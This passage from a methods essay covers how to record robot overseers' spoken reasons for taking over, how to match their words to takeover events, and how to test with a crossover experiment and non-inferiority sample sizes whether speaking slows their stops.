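| Use | What has to be right | Does an error of 0.36 s matter? |
|---|---|---|
| deciding which sensor the robot lacks | the kind of cue | no |
| setting aside a stop that had a hidden cue | the takeover | rarely |
| training the robot to predict the word from its camera | an image that shows the thing | for things that move fast |
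| finding the first bad action before a takeover | the exact step | yes |

The first two uses need very little timing precision. The London instructor stopped or changed lanes about once every 73 seconds on average, so an error of a third of a second would seldom attach his words to the wrong event. Yousefi Zadeh and colleagues avoided step-by-step matching by pairing each tagged manoeuvre with a 15-second clip, about 10 seconds of which came before the manoeuvre. An engineer who only wants to know that a bicycle was the reason for a stop can do the same.

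Timing errors matter more when predicting words from images. A robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels about half a metre in 0.36 seconds, so a kerb will still be in view. A cyclist crossing the camera's view at 5 metres per second covers 1.8 metres in that time, so the chosen image could show an empty road. The engineer could train on all the images in the range of possible times and require the robot to find the cyclist in at least one of them.

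The last use fails. Some of the learning algorithms that mark the actions before a takeover as bad need to know where the mistake began. If the overseer had said "kerb", her word would put the moment she noticed the mistake at eight steps before the takeover, give or take four. A fixed rule that always marks the last eight steps would have an error equal to the variation in her intervention delay. If the delay varied by less than 0.36 seconds, the fixed rule would be more accurate than her words and would require no effort from her.

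### Cutting out the handover

Some engineers prefer to discard the uncertain period around a takeover. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a fleet of up to 96 robots that learned tasks such as packing phones, starting from policies trained partly on human takeovers. The policy plans 30 actions at a time, or about one second of movement. For training, the developers used only plans in which a person had supplied every action, and they dropped the first few possible starting points in each takeover to reduce the influence of hesitation and of abrupt movements as the operator took hold of the controls.

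They were similarly cautious about human reports of failure. When they searched for examples related to a failure, they ignored the final ten frames (a third of a second) of the failed run, partly because the person might have marked the failure late. ValueFormer left out more, skipping several seconds before each takeover. Both methods discard some data to avoid estimating a human delay.

This approach works well for learning how to move, because a hesitant operator is a bad model for a robot. But spoken reasons often arrive in the part that the filter removes. In the example, the overseer says "cyclist" 0.6 seconds into the takeover. If a program deletes that period before it matches words to actions, it can't match the word to the stop it explains. The fleet's developers kept the full recording of every successful run and marked which actions came from a person, so their filter affected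 only what the policy copied. An engineer with the same kind of log can match the words first and filter afterwards.

The filter also removes brief takeovers entirely. A 30-frame takeover contains only one complete 30-action plan, and dropping the first starting point leaves none. If an overseer halts the robot for one second while a cyclist passes, this kind of learner would therefore learn nothing from her actions, and the spoken word "cyclist" would be the only useful information she added to the log.

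## How to record overseers and check that speaking did no harm

An engineer who wants the log to include an overseer's words, such as "cyclist", has to decide when the overseer should speak. The overseer can talk throughout her shift, say one word as she takes over, talk only while nothing is happening, or comment on a recording afterwards. The more she says while the robot is moving, the more she may disrupt her supervision.

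### When the overseer speaks

| When she speaks | What the engineer gains | What it costs or misses |
|---|---|---|
| throughout the shift | cues, near misses, signs that she is waiting to see what happens | possibly later stops, and hours of speech to match to actions |
| one word, just after pressing stop | the cue for that takeover | faults she let pass |
| only in calm stretches | her expectations of the robot and her tolerance for its errors | many sudden cues, unless she mentions them later |
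| over a replay | fuller explanations, with no talking during the shift | up to twice the time, plus forgetting and hindsight |

Asking overseers for a single word has a precedent in research on reading. *How do people interpret information about colorectal cancer screening* used a health leaflet with 66 small red dots, and readers commented each time they reached one. A takeover could prompt an overseer's comment in the same way. Readers could pause at each dot for as long as they liked, but an overseer has to steer, so she should press stop first and then say only a word or two. If attention has a bottleneck, this order keeps the choice of word from delaying the stop. She may still hesitate to take over if she dislikes having to account for it, as Tesla's drivers may have done.

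An overseer who speaks during calm stretches uses attention she can spare from the robot. She might say "it always hugs this wall", or "that was a bike" once the robot is moving again. But she has to judge when the pavement is calm, and that can change while she is mid-sentence.

Gonzalez (2003), in *Verbal Protocols in Real-Time Dynamic Decision-Making*, collected verbal reports during a replay of a task that resembles supervision. Four people ran a simulated water plant, switching pumps on and off to empty tanks before their deadlines. Only a few pumps could run at once, water could arrive at any time, and the clock never stopped. Each trial lasted eight minutes. Right after the last trial, the software replayed every action at its original speed while the participant talked. Gonzalez expected that people would not feel overloaded, because they no longer had to run the plant, and that seeing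 their actions would help them remember.

She also cited the *Fire Chief* experiment, which is good evidence against asking for explanations during a fast task but weaker evidence against plain thinking aloud.

Gonzalez reports that the replay led people to evaluate their decisions instead of just recalling what they had thought. Explaining was one of the two most common things they did in the recordings, and one remark began "I think I wanted to devote resources", which sounds like someone working out a reason. With four participants, the study shows that a replay is workable but not how accurate it is.

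Hertzum (2024), in *Concurrent or Retrospective Thinking Aloud in Usability Tests*, pooled 29 studies that compared speaking during a task with speaking afterwards, mostly in tests of websites, games and other software. People who spoke during the task took 0.43 standard deviations longer to do it. Those who spoke afterwards offered more explanations, but their sessions could be much longer. In one test of a healthcare system, their sessions averaged 87 minutes, compared with 50 for people who spoke during the task.

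Hertzum also describes a study that compared what people said while watching a replay with a record of their eye movements. About 88 per cent of the screen elements people mentioned matched what they had looked at, in the right order, while 9 per cent were misstatements and 3 per cent were fabrications. Those figures are encouraging, but the screen showed people everything they needed to remember. If an overseer reacted to a bell, a delivery robot's silent recording would show her only a clear pavement, which could prompt her to invent a reason. An employer who relies on replays should put a microphone near the overseer and play its sound with the video.

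In another study that Hertzum reviews, people who talked after every task worked more slowly and made more errors than people who talked once at the end, perhaps because expecting to report soon changed how they worked. This is a reason to give an overseer one replay at the end of her shift, although by then she will have forgotten more.

### What to tell her

An overseer who speaks while she works should be asked for her thoughts but not her reasons. In *The Think Aloud Method* (1994), Van Someren, Barnard and Sandberg suggest wordings such as "Please keep talking out loud while solving the problem." They advise against "Tell me what you think" because people may take it as a request for an opinion. They also recommend a short instruction, since people read their own meanings into a long one. *Reflecting on non-reflective action*, a study of questionnaires, asked people to talk "as if you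 were alone in the room speaking to yourself", which discourages them from explaining things to a listener.

An instruction for overseers might read:

"Supervise the robot as you normally would, and say aloud whatever comes into your mind. You don't need to explain anything or use full sentences. If the robot needs stopping, stop it first."

The last sentence is an addition for safety. It gives her permission to abandon a remark, and the employer should repeat it during practice.

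Van Someren and colleagues find that most people talk freely after a few minutes to a quarter of an hour of practice. They advise against using anyone who still struggles after that. Practice also lets the experimenter correct people who start analysing themselves. In a trial with golfers, *Investigating the Comparative Suitability of Traditional and Task-Specific Think Aloud Training* reports that training with examples from golf did not change how much golfers said or what kind of thing they said, but they found it clearer than the traditional exercises. An overseer could therefore start with mental arithmetic and then practise on a recording of a robot, where stopping late can't hurt anyone.

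Researchers differ on how long to let a silence last. *Exploring the use of metacognitive monitoring cues following a diagram completion intervention* reminded people to talk after five seconds, and the questionnaire study reminded them after ten. Both studies used tasks that could be paused. Van Someren and colleagues give an example closer to supervision, in which a power-plant operator stops talking and quickly takes a series of actions. When the experimenter repeats the instruction to talk, the operator becomes irritated and starts to work differently.

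When an overseer falls silent, a reasonable rule would be to wait at least 30 seconds before reminding her to speak, to say only "keep talking", and to give no reminder while she is in control or while anything is close to the robot. Software can apply most of this rule because the log records who is in control.

An employer should write these rules down, because professionals who run think-aloud sessions often don't follow them. *Practices and Challenges of Using Think-Aloud Protocols in Industry* surveyed 197 user-testing specialists in 2018, of whom 169 used the method.

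| What they did | Share of the 169 |
|---|---|
| asked only for thoughts that came naturally | 7% |
| also asked for feelings | 80% |
| also asked people to describe their actions | 55% |
| prompted people with questions during the session | 78% |
| almost never held a practice session | 61% |

These habits suit finding faults in a product, where a tester's opinion is useful and losing a few seconds does no harm. *Talking About Thinking Aloud* also describes questioning people during the session as the most popular approach, although the questions affect what people do. If a robotics company asks its product-testing team to record overseers and gives no further guidance, the team will probably collect explanations.

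### Careful instructions and a beep

Good instructions may not remove the delay. In *Thinking Aloud in the Presence of Interruptions and Time Constraints*, Hertzum and Holmegaard (2013) copied their instructions from Ericsson and Simon, gave people four practice tasks, and waited for 30 seconds of silence before reminding them to talk. Thirty-two people then tried to crack four-digit codes, and half of the people thought aloud. Participants had 25 seconds for each guess on some codes. A sound, a white square or both interrupted them every 15 to 25 seconds on most codes, and they had to click on a bar and match a shape or colour.

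Thinking aloud did not reliably change how many codes people cracked or how long they took, even with the time limit. People who thought aloud did respond to interruptions more slowly, averaging 3.71 seconds against 3.38 for the others. Those times include the clicking and matching, so part of the difference may have come after people noticed the signal. Hertzum and Holmegaard suggest that those thinking aloud either noticed the signals later or took longer to switch tasks. This was one reliable result among many comparisons in a fairly small study, so it needs repeating, but responding to a beep during demanding work is more like noticing a bicycle bell than cracking a code is.

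Hertzum and Holmegaard also report that the 2011 meta-analysis by Fox and colleagues compared 12 studies with time limits to 35 without, and found that thinking aloud had much the same effect on performance in both groups. Fox and colleagues inferred that the time limits had been generous enough for people to finish while talking. Hertzum and Holmegaard explain their own result differently. They argue that a time limit reveals how talking affects performance only when people have enough time to do the task silently but not while speaking, and that few tasks meet this condition.

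This is less reassuring for an overseer, because she meets hazards with many different deadlines. Suppose the time available to stop the robot is spread evenly between 0 and 5 seconds, and she needs 1 second when she is silent. She will be too late for 20 per cent of hazards. If talking adds a third of a second, she will be too late for about 27 per cent, which includes about one hazard in 15 that she would have stopped in time had she been silent.

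### From recordings to labels

Transcribing a recording by hand takes about ten times as long as the recording, according to Van Someren and colleagues, so an eight-hour shift would take about 80 hours. Wurgaft and colleagues automated both transcription and analysis in their study of arithmetic puzzles. Whisper transcribed the speech, and a language model turned each transcript into a graph showing which calculations the person tried and in what order. A program checked each graph for impossible steps and sent faulty ones back to the model up to five times.

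To measure agreement, two of the researchers coded the same 50 recordings by hand. They counted the changes needed to turn one coder's graph into another's and divided by the size of the graphs. All seven language models tested agreed with the researchers less than the researchers agreed with each other (p < 0.002 for each model), though for the best models the two ranges of scores overlapped a good deal. The models are now more than a year old, so newer ones may come closer.

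In their study, software checked every 20 seconds whether people were talking and prompted the quiet ones. Even so, 1,240 of the 6,400 recordings (19 per cent) contained nothing relevant to the puzzle. Overseers doing their regular job may be more diligent than people recruited online for a short study, but an engineer should still expect some recordings to contain no relevant speech.

Sorting an overseer's remarks is easier than drawing a graph, because each takeover needs one label, such as "bicycle", "kerb" or "no reason given". The engineer can copy the 50-recording check. Suppose two people label 50 takeovers as having a hidden cue or a visible one, and agree on 44, or 88 per cent. Some of that agreement is luck. If each of them calls 40 per cent of takeovers hidden, they would agree by chance 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 per cent of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, gives the share of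 the remaining agreement that they achieved:

κ = (0.88 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.75

The language model should then do about as well when compared with each person. It should get only the transcript. If it also gets the camera footage, it can infer "kerb" from the picture, and if it is told which sounds the researchers played, it may interpret a mumble as "bike".

### A test with planted cues

Even with these precautions, an employer's overseers may supervise less well while talking than in silence. To find out, the employer can have each overseer work both ways in simulation. This crossover design compares each person with herself, so a naturally slow overseer doesn't distort the result. When speaking, the overseers should use whichever method the employer plans to adopt.

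Each overseer works four blocks. Half of them work in the order silent, speaking, speaking, silent, and the other half in the reverse order. This balances tiredness between the silent and speaking blocks. For example, if tiredness adds 20 milliseconds to an overseer's response time after each block, the delays in the four blocks are 0, 20, 40 and 60 milliseconds, and the silent and speaking blocks both average 30.

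The simulated robot follows the same script for everyone until the overseer takes over, and returns to the script afterwards. The researchers write two matched sets of events, so that nobody hears the same bell twice. Half of the overseers meet set A in silence and set B while speaking, and the rest do the opposite. Each set contains:

- hidden cues, such as a bell behind the robot with no cyclist on camera
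- visible faults, including slow drifts towards the kerb as well as sudden swerves
- harmless events, such as a shop door's bell or a bicycle on the far side of the road

Some of the hidden cues should come with a decoy, such as a pedestrian standing well ahead while the bell rings behind. An overseer who makes up reasons will then have a plausible one to give, much as Maier's participants had the useless hint.

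Speaking may create a habit that lasts into later silent blocks, which would shrink the measured difference between speaking and silence. The researchers can check for this by comparing only the first blocks, before anyone has switched, though this is less precise because it compares different people.

They should measure four things:

1. **Delay** runs from the start of the cue to the stop. Suppose an overseer in silence stops for nine clear cues after 1.0 seconds and a faint one after 2.0, for an average of 1.1. While speaking, she stops for the clear ones after 1.1 seconds and misses the faint one. Her average is still 1.1, although she has become both slower and less reliable. Counting a miss as later than any stop and taking the median gives 1.0 against 1.1, which shows the slowdown.
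2. **Misses** are hazards that passed without a stop.
3. **False alarms** are stops for harmless events. Together with misses, they show whether speaking has changed the overseer's ability to tell danger from safety or only her threshold for stopping. Her ability is *d′* = *z*(share of hazards stopped) − *z*(share of harmless events stopped), where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The lower threshold in the earlier example, which raised these shares from 84 and 16 per cent to 93 and 31, leaves *d′* at about 2.0.
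4. **The share of hidden cues named** is *q*. The researchers should count false reasons separately, and compare *q* with the score of a stranger who guesses from the robot's log.

### How many overseers

Many experiments on speaking looked for a difference and found none, but a small study can easily miss a real effect. If six overseers were 150 milliseconds slower on average while talking, and the standard deviation of that slowdown across overseers were 250 milliseconds, the result would not be statistically significant. Researchers should instead choose the largest delay they would accept and test whether the true delay is smaller, which medical researchers call a non-inferiority test.

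A limit of 100 milliseconds would be sensible for the delivery robot. In that time, a robot that acts ten times a second takes one action, and a cyclist at 5 metres per second covers half a metre.

The number of overseers, *n*, depends on the limit and on how much the difference between speaking and silence varies from one overseer to the next. Suppose that spread, a standard deviation, is 250 milliseconds. The researchers accept a 5 per cent risk of passing a method that really adds 100 milliseconds, which corresponds to 1.645 on the normal curve. They also want an 80 per cent chance of passing a method that adds nothing, which corresponds to 0.842. Then

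*n* = ((1.645 + 0.842) × 250 / 100)² = 38.7

or 39 overseers. An exact calculation for a small sample adds one or two, and 44 would allow for a few dropouts and divide evenly among the four combinations of order and event set.

With 39 overseers, the margin of error on the average is 1.645 × 250 / √39, or 66 milliseconds. The method therefore passes only if the overseers were, on average, less than 34 milliseconds slower while speaking.

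The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that speaking adds no delay. If speaking adds 50 milliseconds, the test has to distinguish 50 from the limit of 100, and the same formula gives 155 overseers. An employer who expects a small delay needs a bigger study or a higher limit.

More cues per person would also reduce the number of overseers needed. The 250-millisecond spread comes partly from real differences between people and partly from noise, because each person is measured only a few times. Suppose an overseer's response varies by 600 milliseconds from one cue to the next, and she meets 20 cues in each condition. The difference between her two averages then has noise of √(2 × 600² / 20) = 190 milliseconds, so real differences between people account for about 163. With 40 cues in each condition, the noise falls to 134, the total spread to 211 and the number of overseers to 28.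 But cues that come too often keep people unusually alert. At one every two minutes, 40 cues take 80 minutes in each condition, and cues on a real pavement are probably rarer still.

Misses need a separate sample size calculation. If the change in miss rate has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across overseers, 25 people are enough to rule out an increase of 5 points, but 155 are needed to rule out an increase of 2 points. A study of 39 people could therefore show that speech adds little delay but be too small to rule out one extra missed cyclist in every 50.

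### What the results would mean

| Result | Position it favours |
|---|---|
| added delay below the limit, with steady misses and false alarms | Ericsson and Simon: voicing thoughts leaves the task largely undisturbed |
| added delay clearly above the limit, or more misses | Russo and colleagues: speaking can alter the task and needs testing each time |
| *d′* unchanged, with more false alarms | speaking changes the overseer's threshold, so an agent would learn a more cautious style |
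| most hidden cues named, with few false reasons | the case for training agents on spoken reasons |
| few cues named, or the decoy named often | Nisbett and Wilson: people give plausible causes in place of real ones |

With a large enough sample, the method could pass even if speaking slowed people by a measurable 40 milliseconds. If the average delay is 60 milliseconds with 39 overseers, the true delay could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 126 milliseconds, so the result is inconclusive. The researchers should then recruit more people under a rule they fixed before the study, because adding people until the method passes would raise the risk of approving a harmful one.

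If speaking delays stops mainly in busy scenes, that would favour the shared-supply account of attention over the bottleneck account. The researchers should therefore report quiet and busy scenes separately. They should also report the slowest stop times alongside the median, because a bottleneck delays only some stops.

The measured delay and naming rate also show whether speech would improve the log. The earlier calculation of wrong labels assumed a delay of half a second. For a delay of *d* seconds, speech improves the labels when the share of takeovers with a hidden cue is greater than

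*d* / (*d* + *q*)

If overseers name half of the hidden cues, that share is 17 per cent for a delay of 0.1 seconds and 44 per cent for 0.4 seconds, the delay that Young and colleagues found in trained commentators. The experiment can't show whether the share on a real pavement reaches either figure, because the researchers chose how many bells to ring. The employer would have to estimate the share from real shifts, for example by having a second person review a sample of takeovers using a sound recording.
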